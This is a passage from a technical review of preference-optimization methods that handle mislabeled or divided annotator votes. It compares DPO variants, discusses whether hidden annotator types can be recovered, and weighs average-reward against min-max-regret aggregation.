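A bad response may contain good sentences, so PORT weights tokens instead of whole pairs. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch, then compares the preferred and rejected responses' tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks higher, that position gets less weight. The weight is $1.5\,e^{-0.3\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the rejected token's percentile rank minus the preferred token's, between −1 and 1. The researchers chose both constants by trying different values on held-out data.

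With these constants, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so no position counts for less than it would in DPO, and part of the effect resembles training with a $\beta$ 1.5 times as large. On HH with 40% of labels flipped, PORT had a win rate of 65.9%, compared with 61.8% for Dr.DPO and 53.4% for DPO. On another dataset with 30% of labels flipped, PORT beat every other method on Llama 2 7B but only matched the best filtering method on Qwen3 4B. Zhu and colleagues list wDPO, which works on whole responses, as a baseline, but their main tables have no results for it.

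### What happens to the thirty votes for B

The 70/30 example shows how much each estimate can change the result. For PLC-DPO, the table assumes equal constants, full correction strength, and margins one standard deviation above average for the A votes and one below for the B votes. For the meta-reweighted method, it uses the average weights from the summaries with 20% of labels flipped, treating the A votes as the unflipped labels.

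| Method | Assumption | Fitted share of A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| PLC-DPO | As above | 0.86 | 18.4 |
| RE-PO, one imaginary annotator | Reliability of 0.9 | 0.75 | 11.0 |
| RE-PO, annotators identified | B voters side with the majority on 80% of other pairs | 0.93 | 26.4 |
| RE-PO, annotators identified | B voters oppose the majority on every pair | approaches 1 | grows without limit |
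| Meta-reweighted, translated prompts | As above | 0.83 | 16.2 |
| Meta-reweighted, ideal trusted labels | 30% sincerely prefer B | 0.70 | 8.5 |

PLC-DPO treats the 30 votes for B as about 21 votes for A and about eight for B. This is right if most of the B votes are misclicks. If everyone shares the same uncertainty, it overstates how much people favor A. If there are two camps, it trains the model on the opposite of what most of the B voters meant.

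Before its network is trained, the meta-reweighted method uses the fixed rule, $\sigma(\beta m)$, which exactly cancels the extra weight that DPO gives to badly fitted votes. At every margin, the two sides' votes then push in opposite directions in a ratio of 70 to 30, so the margin never settles. To stop this, the network has to learn a flatter curve, but the translated prompts give it no direct information about how many people prefer B.

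The minority fares worst under RE-PO when the method can identify annotators, even though that is when it has the most information about the two camps. Thirty people who vote together on pair after pair are clearly not clicking at random, yet their consistency raises the estimated probability that their labels are wrong. The votes alone don't justify that conclusion. If the camps disagree on every pair, a reliability of 1 for the A camp and 0 for the B camp fits the data perfectly, but swapping the two reliabilities and having the model prefer B fits equally well. RE-PO ends up favoring the A camp because everyone starts with the same high reliability and the A camp has more votes.

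## Recovering hidden groups, and what two-way choices cannot reveal

RE-PO treats people who keep voting against the majority as unreliable because it assumes that every pair has one correct answer. A developer could instead assume several types of annotator, infer each person's type from their votes, and train a model for each type. This doesn't require recording anyone's age, country or religion. Whether it works depends on how many votes each person casts and how many responses they choose between.

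### Three populations with the same votes

In the 70/30 example, let $p$ be the probability that a particular person picks A, which may differ from person to person. If the voters are a random sample and each votes once, the probability that any one vote goes to A is the population average, $\bar p$. The votes are independent, so a particular sequence of 70 votes for A and 30 for B has probability

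$$\bar p^{\,70}(1-\bar p)^{30}.$$

The formula depends on the population only through the average $p$. That average is 0.7 if everyone has a $p$ of 0.7, and also if 70% of people have a $p$ of 1 and the rest have a $p$ of 0. The hesitant population and the divided one therefore produce every possible set of votes with the same probability. Collecting a million votes would give a more precise estimate of the average but would not show which population the votes came from.

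A third population also fits. Forty percent of people firmly prefer A, and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out the full range of possibilities. Call the probability that a person picks A minus the probability that they pick B their lean. Let $\mu$ be the average lean, $\tau$ the variance of the lean across people, which measures lasting disagreement, and $\alpha$ the share of answers that hide a tie or some other lack of preference. Single anonymous votes determine $\mu$ but allow any values of the other two that satisfy

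$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2 .$$

A 70/30 split gives a $\mu$ of 0.4, so $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.6 and $\tau$ anything from 0 to $0.84-\alpha$. The proof assumes that people without a preference pick either response with equal probability. If they tended to pick the first one on the screen, even $\mu$ would be uncertain.

Asking some people the same question twice reveals $\tau$, and adding a "no preference" button reveals $\alpha$.

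| Population | Single votes, A/B | People who contradict themselves when asked twice | Votes with a "no preference" button, A/B/neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared uncertainty | 70/30 | 42% | 70/30/0 |
| Two camps | 70/30 | 0% | 70/30/0 |
| 40% prefer A, 60% have no preference | 70/30 | 30% | 40/0/60 |

In all three populations, two different people disagree 42% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves, is always $\tau/2$. Asking ten of the hundred voters again would usually distinguish shared uncertainty from two camps, since ten uncertain people would all repeat their answers only 0.4% of the time. Mixed populations need more repeats.

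The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes hesitation look like firm disagreement. Lasting disagreement may also not be about values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator can be consistent, and clearer instructions may resolve the disagreement.

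### Why opposite tastes cancel out

Real datasets spread votes over many pairs, but Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this isn't enough in general to recover hidden groups. They assume that every response has known features, such as relevance and style, and that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $v$ be a person's weights and $d$ the difference in features between two responses. The person picks the first response with probability $\sigma(v\cdot d)$.

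Now suppose that half the population has weights $v$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, $-v$. The votes split evenly on every pair, whatever $v$ is, so two passionate camps look the same as a population with no preferences at all. The same algebra works for unequal camps. With $z = v\cdot d$,

$$0.7\,\sigma(z) + 0.3\,\sigma(-z) = 0.4\,\sigma(z) + 0.6\cdot\tfrac12 .$$

The left side describes a 70/30 split between opposite camps, and the right side describes a population where 40% share the majority's tastes and 60% don't care. Both populations give the same choice probabilities on every pair, so adding more prompts doesn't help tell them apart. A developer could safely ignore people who don't care, but not a 30% minority who want the opposite.

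The result shows only that some populations are indistinguishable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two-way comparisons of at least five items almost always determine both types' scores if there are exactly two types and each follows the Bradley-Terry model. The exceptions have measure zero, meaning that scores drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of hitting one. Types with exactly opposite preferences are among the exceptions. This is why *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which requires a unique answer for every population, from generic identifiability, which allows such exceptions.

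The theorem may help little in practice with preference data. It assumes that we know the exact choice probabilities for every pair of items, but preference datasets rarely compare five responses to one prompt in all ten pairs. Separating nearly opposite camps would probably also take a great many votes.

### Choosing among three responses

Suppose a third response, C, lies halfway between A and B. In the divided population, the A camp ranks C above B and the B camp ranks C above A. If their preferences are firm, every two-way vote still splits 70/30. If everyone instead picks a favorite from all three, A gets 70% of the votes, B gets 30% and C gets none. In the population where 60% don't care, the indifferent people spread their votes evenly and the totals are 60%, 20% and 20%, so C's share of the vote distinguishes the two populations.

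Chidambaram and colleagues generalize this with a theorem that the economists Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari published in 2012. If each of infinitely many people picks one favorite from at least three responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of $v$. The theorem requires that:

- rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the logistic formula;
- very strong tastes are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution;
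- the features vary in every direction, including around zero;
- the responses a person sees don't depend on that person's tastes.

The last condition fails when people write their own prompts, as PRISM participants did. The theorem also depends on the logistic formula. A population in which everyone picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and never picks C, would produce the same votes on these three responses as the two camps. The theorem can rule this population out only by assuming how a hesitant person's choices from different sets of responses are related. Repeated votes can rule it out without that assumption. The theorem also doesn't give the number of people needed, or cover rewards that are nonlinear in the features.

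Collecting many two-way votes from the same person also solves the problem. If that person's comparisons vary in every feature direction, their choice probabilities determine $v$. But the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features, and a typical PRISM participant makes 19 comparisons, far too few to cover the features of a realistic reward model.

### DPO with hidden types

The method that Chidambaram and colleagues propose, EM-DPO, trains $K$ language models, one for each hidden type. It uses expectation-maximization, the procedure behind RE-PO, but estimates each annotator's type instead of their reliability. Let $\eta_k$ be the estimated share of annotators who belong to type $k$, and $P_k$ the probability that model $k$ gives to a recorded choice. The estimated probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ is

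$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_{l}\eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)} .$$

The program then sets each $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators, trains model $k$ with DPO while multiplying the loss on each of annotator $i$'s pairs by $\gamma_{ik}$, and repeats.

In the RE-PO example, Lena voted against the model's ranking on all three pairs. Suppose now that there are two equally common types of people, each with its own model. The first model gives each of her choices a probability of 0.2, and the second gives each 0.6. The products are 0.008 and 0.216, so she belongs to the second type with a probability of 96%. Her votes therefore train the second model at nearly full weight instead of being reversed. With only one of her votes, the probability would be 75%.

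When everyone votes only once and on the same pair, the procedure's result depends on its starting values. The table shows the results for the 70/30 votes when the procedure starts with two types of equal size.

| Starting probabilities of A | Final sizes of the types | Final probabilities of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 66% and 34% | 0.95 and 0.21 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 54% and 46% | 0.78 and 0.61 |

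Both results fit the votes perfectly, but the first has two opposed groups, while in the second both groups lean towards A. If the models start out identical, they never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from groups found by K-means, a standard clustering method, and list sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation.

The EM-DPO experiments used Mistral 7B and simulated annotators. The first dataset, built from GlobalOpinionQA, had 1,500 annotators, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each answered 32 questions according to their country's poll results. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs ranked correctly.

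| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| DPO with true country labels | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO gained three points for Britain, the smallest group, but lost almost two for Indonesia, and its average was only half a point above ordinary DPO's. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasize that its margins were 29 to 39% larger in every country, but as with MixDPO, margins can grow without the model ranking more pairs correctly. The scores also use whichever of EM-DPO's models scored best on each country's test data, while a real system would have to work out which model to give each user.

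The second dataset tested the theory about three-way choices. Each simulated annotator had one of three personalities and made a single choice between phrases that might describe them. Two of the personalities, each held by 30% of annotators, were exact opposites. With two-way choices, EM-DPO ranked 51.5% and 55.0% of pairs correctly for these two groups, close to guessing. With three-way choices it reached 58.4% for both, but models trained with the true labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, a single DPO model did better than either version of EM-DPO.

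The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the theory may not explain all of it. Picking one phrase out of three rejects two alternatives, so each annotator also supplied more information than a two-way choice would. A control test without opposite personalities would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra information alone.

### One model for all the types

If the developer can't tell which type a user belongs to, one model has to serve everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues choose that model with MinMax Regret Aggregation, which tries to make the largest regret of any type as small as possible. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own model minus the average reward it gets from the shared one.

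The program starts with equal weights on the types. It trains the shared model briefly with DPO, giving each annotator's pairs a weight that combines the type weights with that annotator's $\gamma_{ik}$. It then measures each type's regret, raises the weights of the types with the most regret, and repeats. This resembles worst-group training, except that a type with inconsistent votes doesn't keep gaining weight, because its regret is zero once the model fits it as well as possible.

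On the country data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the type models at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets are calculated for the groups EM-DPO inferred, not the real ones. The personality results list four groups, although only three personalities existed. If the clustering missed a minority, the model could serve it badly without affecting the largest regret.

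The number of types is also set by hand. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types using validation data from every true group. They suggest that in practice a developer could collect extensive preferences from a small, diverse set of users, but the developer would again have to decide what counts as diverse.

### The case for average reward

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model should maximize the average reward across user types. A person's choices determine their rewards only up to an added constant, because adding 5 points to their reward for every response changes none of their choices. A sensible method of combining people's rewards should therefore rank the responses the same way whatever constant is added to each person's rewards.

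Maximizing the lowest reward fails this test. Suppose one type scores A at 2 and B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher minimum if the first type's scores all rise by 5, but A does if they all fall by 5. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards passes. They recommend weighting everyone equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

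The proof covers rules that score a response using only the rewards for that response. It doesn't cover regret, which compares a type's reward with the best reward that type could have had, so the constants cancel. Average reward and min-max regret are therefore both defensible targets, and they can lead to different models. Suppose the 70 people in the A camp score A 3 points above B, and the 30 in the B camp score B 3 points above A. The average gap is $0.7\times3-0.3\times3=1.2$, which favors A. Under min-max regret, ignoring the penalty for drift, the model writes each response half the time. If the B camp instead scores B 9 points higher, the average favors B, and under min-max regret the model writes B three quarters of the time.

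That change barely affects anonymous votes. If choices follow the logistic formula, A gets 68% of the vote in the first case and 67% in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two responses and two types, no algorithm can reliably rank responses by average reward from any number of anonymous two-way votes. Their proof makes everyone's preferences, say, 100 times stronger and adds indifferent people until the original voters make up 1% of the population. The average reward stays the same, but the votes approach an even split and stop carrying information. Extra assumptions, such as a known small number of types, could make the problem solvable.

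DPO can therefore miss this target even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, 90% of people slightly prefer one response and 10% find it offensive. The other response has the higher average reward, but the first gets 56% of the votes, so DPO favors the first.

### What two linked votes add

A little annotator information helps. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of votes that come from the same person, not the person's identity or type. A separate model learns from these how often one person's choices go together. It then estimates $J$, the probability that the same person would pick A twice. If $q$ is the share of votes for A, the variance of the reward gap across people is approximately

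$$V = \frac{J-q^2}{\sigma'(\beta m)^2},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. The method adds $\tfrac12\sigma''(\beta m)V$ to DPO's implied probability, with $\sigma''$ the curvature. When most people's gaps favor A but vary widely, the vote is closer to even than the average gap would suggest, and the extra term corrects for this.

In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types, ordinary DPO favored responses in the middle, while the average reward was highest on either side. The correction moved the model towards the better responses, and it worked best when it was larger than the theory implies.

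The approximation assumes that disagreement is modest. In the 70/30 example with shared uncertainty, $J$ is 0.49, so $V$ is zero and the method reduces to DPO. With two firm camps, $J$ is 0.7 and the method detects the division, but the corrected probability of A never exceeds about 0.51 at any positive margin, which is too low to match the 70% vote.

### When every type votes on every pair

Shirali and colleagues also consider the best possible data, in which one person of every type votes on every pair and all types are equally common. In that case, a simple loss reaches the target by applying DPO to only the unanimous pairs, with $\beta$ multiplied by the number of types.

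To see why it works, suppose one type's reward gap is 3 in favor of A and another's is 1 in favor of B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both pick A 25.6% of the time and both pick B 3.5% of the time. The ratio is about 7.4, or $e^2$, where the exponent is the sum of the gaps, 3 − 1. The logarithm of the ratio of unanimous votes therefore gives the sum, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

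The drawback is that the loss ignores every split vote. A loss is called consistent if minimizing it leads to the right model given unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. If ten types each chose at random between the two responses, only 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous, and if the types formed two firmly opposed camps, none would be.

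The theorem applies to losses that train the language model directly and depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the model and the reference model assign to the responses. It doesn't rule out approximations such as the variance correction, or methods that take an extra step. For example, a developer could train a reward model for each type, average their scores, use the averages to relabel the pairs and then run DPO. This uses all the votes but requires training and storing a model for every type.

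In a test with Llama 3 8B, one type of simulated voter preferred long text, one preferred short text and one preferred medium-length text. Ordinary DPO matched the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimous-vote loss matched it on 71.7%. But the researchers kept drawing new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, and the result doesn't account for the votes they discarded.

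### Why the margin is not enough

These results limit every weighting method that relies on the margin. If everyone prefers A but 30% of votes are misclicks, the votes look the same as when 70% of people sincerely prefer A and 30% sincerely prefer B, so training ends with the same margins and weights. A rule that halves the weight of the B votes reduces the influence of errors in the first case and of a minority in the second.

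Replacing a hand-set rule with a learned one doesn't help if the learning uses only the same votes, and neither does ranking pairs by loss or tracking how much their margins fluctuate. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two populations produce the same anonymous votes, any test to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

A rule can still favor minorities by raising the weight of every badly fitted vote, as Just Train Twice does, but this also amplifies errors. The text of the prompts may offer some evidence, which the margin doesn't, about whether dissenting votes are sincere or mistaken. If they are common on questions about grief and rare on arithmetic, sincere disagreement about religious replies is a more plausible explanation than random misclicks. But annotators might also be more careless with emotional questions.

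### Data that could stand in for demographic labels

A developer who wants to separate dissent from error needs to collect more than single two-way votes. Most of the options are less intrusive than asking people about their religion or ethnicity.

| Extra data | What it adds | Main cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes | Separates hesitation from lasting disagreement | One more judgment per repeat | Must link two answers |
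| Anonymous annotator identifiers | Connect a person's votes on different pairs | Very little, if recorded from the start | A long voting record can reveal beliefs |
| Three-way choices | Separate opposite tastes from indifference, given a model of choice | Reading a third response | No need to link votes |
| Recorded reasons | Suggest what people disagree about | An extra click or sentence | Reasons can reveal beliefs |
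| Demographic labels | Compare groups chosen in advance | Recruiting and surveying each group | Often sensitive |

Anonymous identifiers probably offer the most benefit for the effort. Platforms that pay annotators already know who cast each vote, so they could release a random code in place of each name. These codes help a minority only if the method uses them to look for types of annotator, as EM-DPO does and RE-PO does not. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) estimates that grouping people this way takes a number of comparisons per type roughly proportional to the number of types times the number of items. That is manageable for a fixed catalogue of films, but a chatbot's responses are nearly always new, so the number of items keeps growing.

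Repeating a tenth of the questions would add about a tenth to the labeling budget, and the developer could delete the link between each pair of answers after calculating how often people contradicted themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also recommends small repeated subsets, but leaves open how small they can be. Demographic labels would not be a substitute for repeated questions, since in a study of harm ratings, people's demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent they were.

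Discarding inconsistent annotators to reduce noise may also remove a more permissive point of view. In the same study, the less consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The evidence on recorded reasons is weaker. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators marked whether they chose a response for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful. The link between sharing a reason and agreeing on the answer narrowly missed statistical significance. Reading patterns were more informative, as annotators who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed with others more often. The researchers interpret this back-and-forth as indecision.

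A recorded opinion can also replace a group name in the prompt. The method in *No Preference Left Behind* attaches a belief to each preference pair, such as how strongly the person agrees with a statement. The model learns to generate a belief about as often as people hold it, then write a response that fits that belief. In the two-camp example, it would ideally write A seven times out of ten, whereas DPO writes A almost every time. The beliefs in the experiments came from survey answers and film ratings, so it's unclear whether reasons that annotators give in passing would work as well.

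Developers still need demographic labels to check whether a model fails particular groups of people. Types inferred from votes might reflect a taste for long answers or bullet points, and a model could serve all of those types well while still failing older users or people in a particular country. The check requires labels for at least a test sample, but not for the whole training set.
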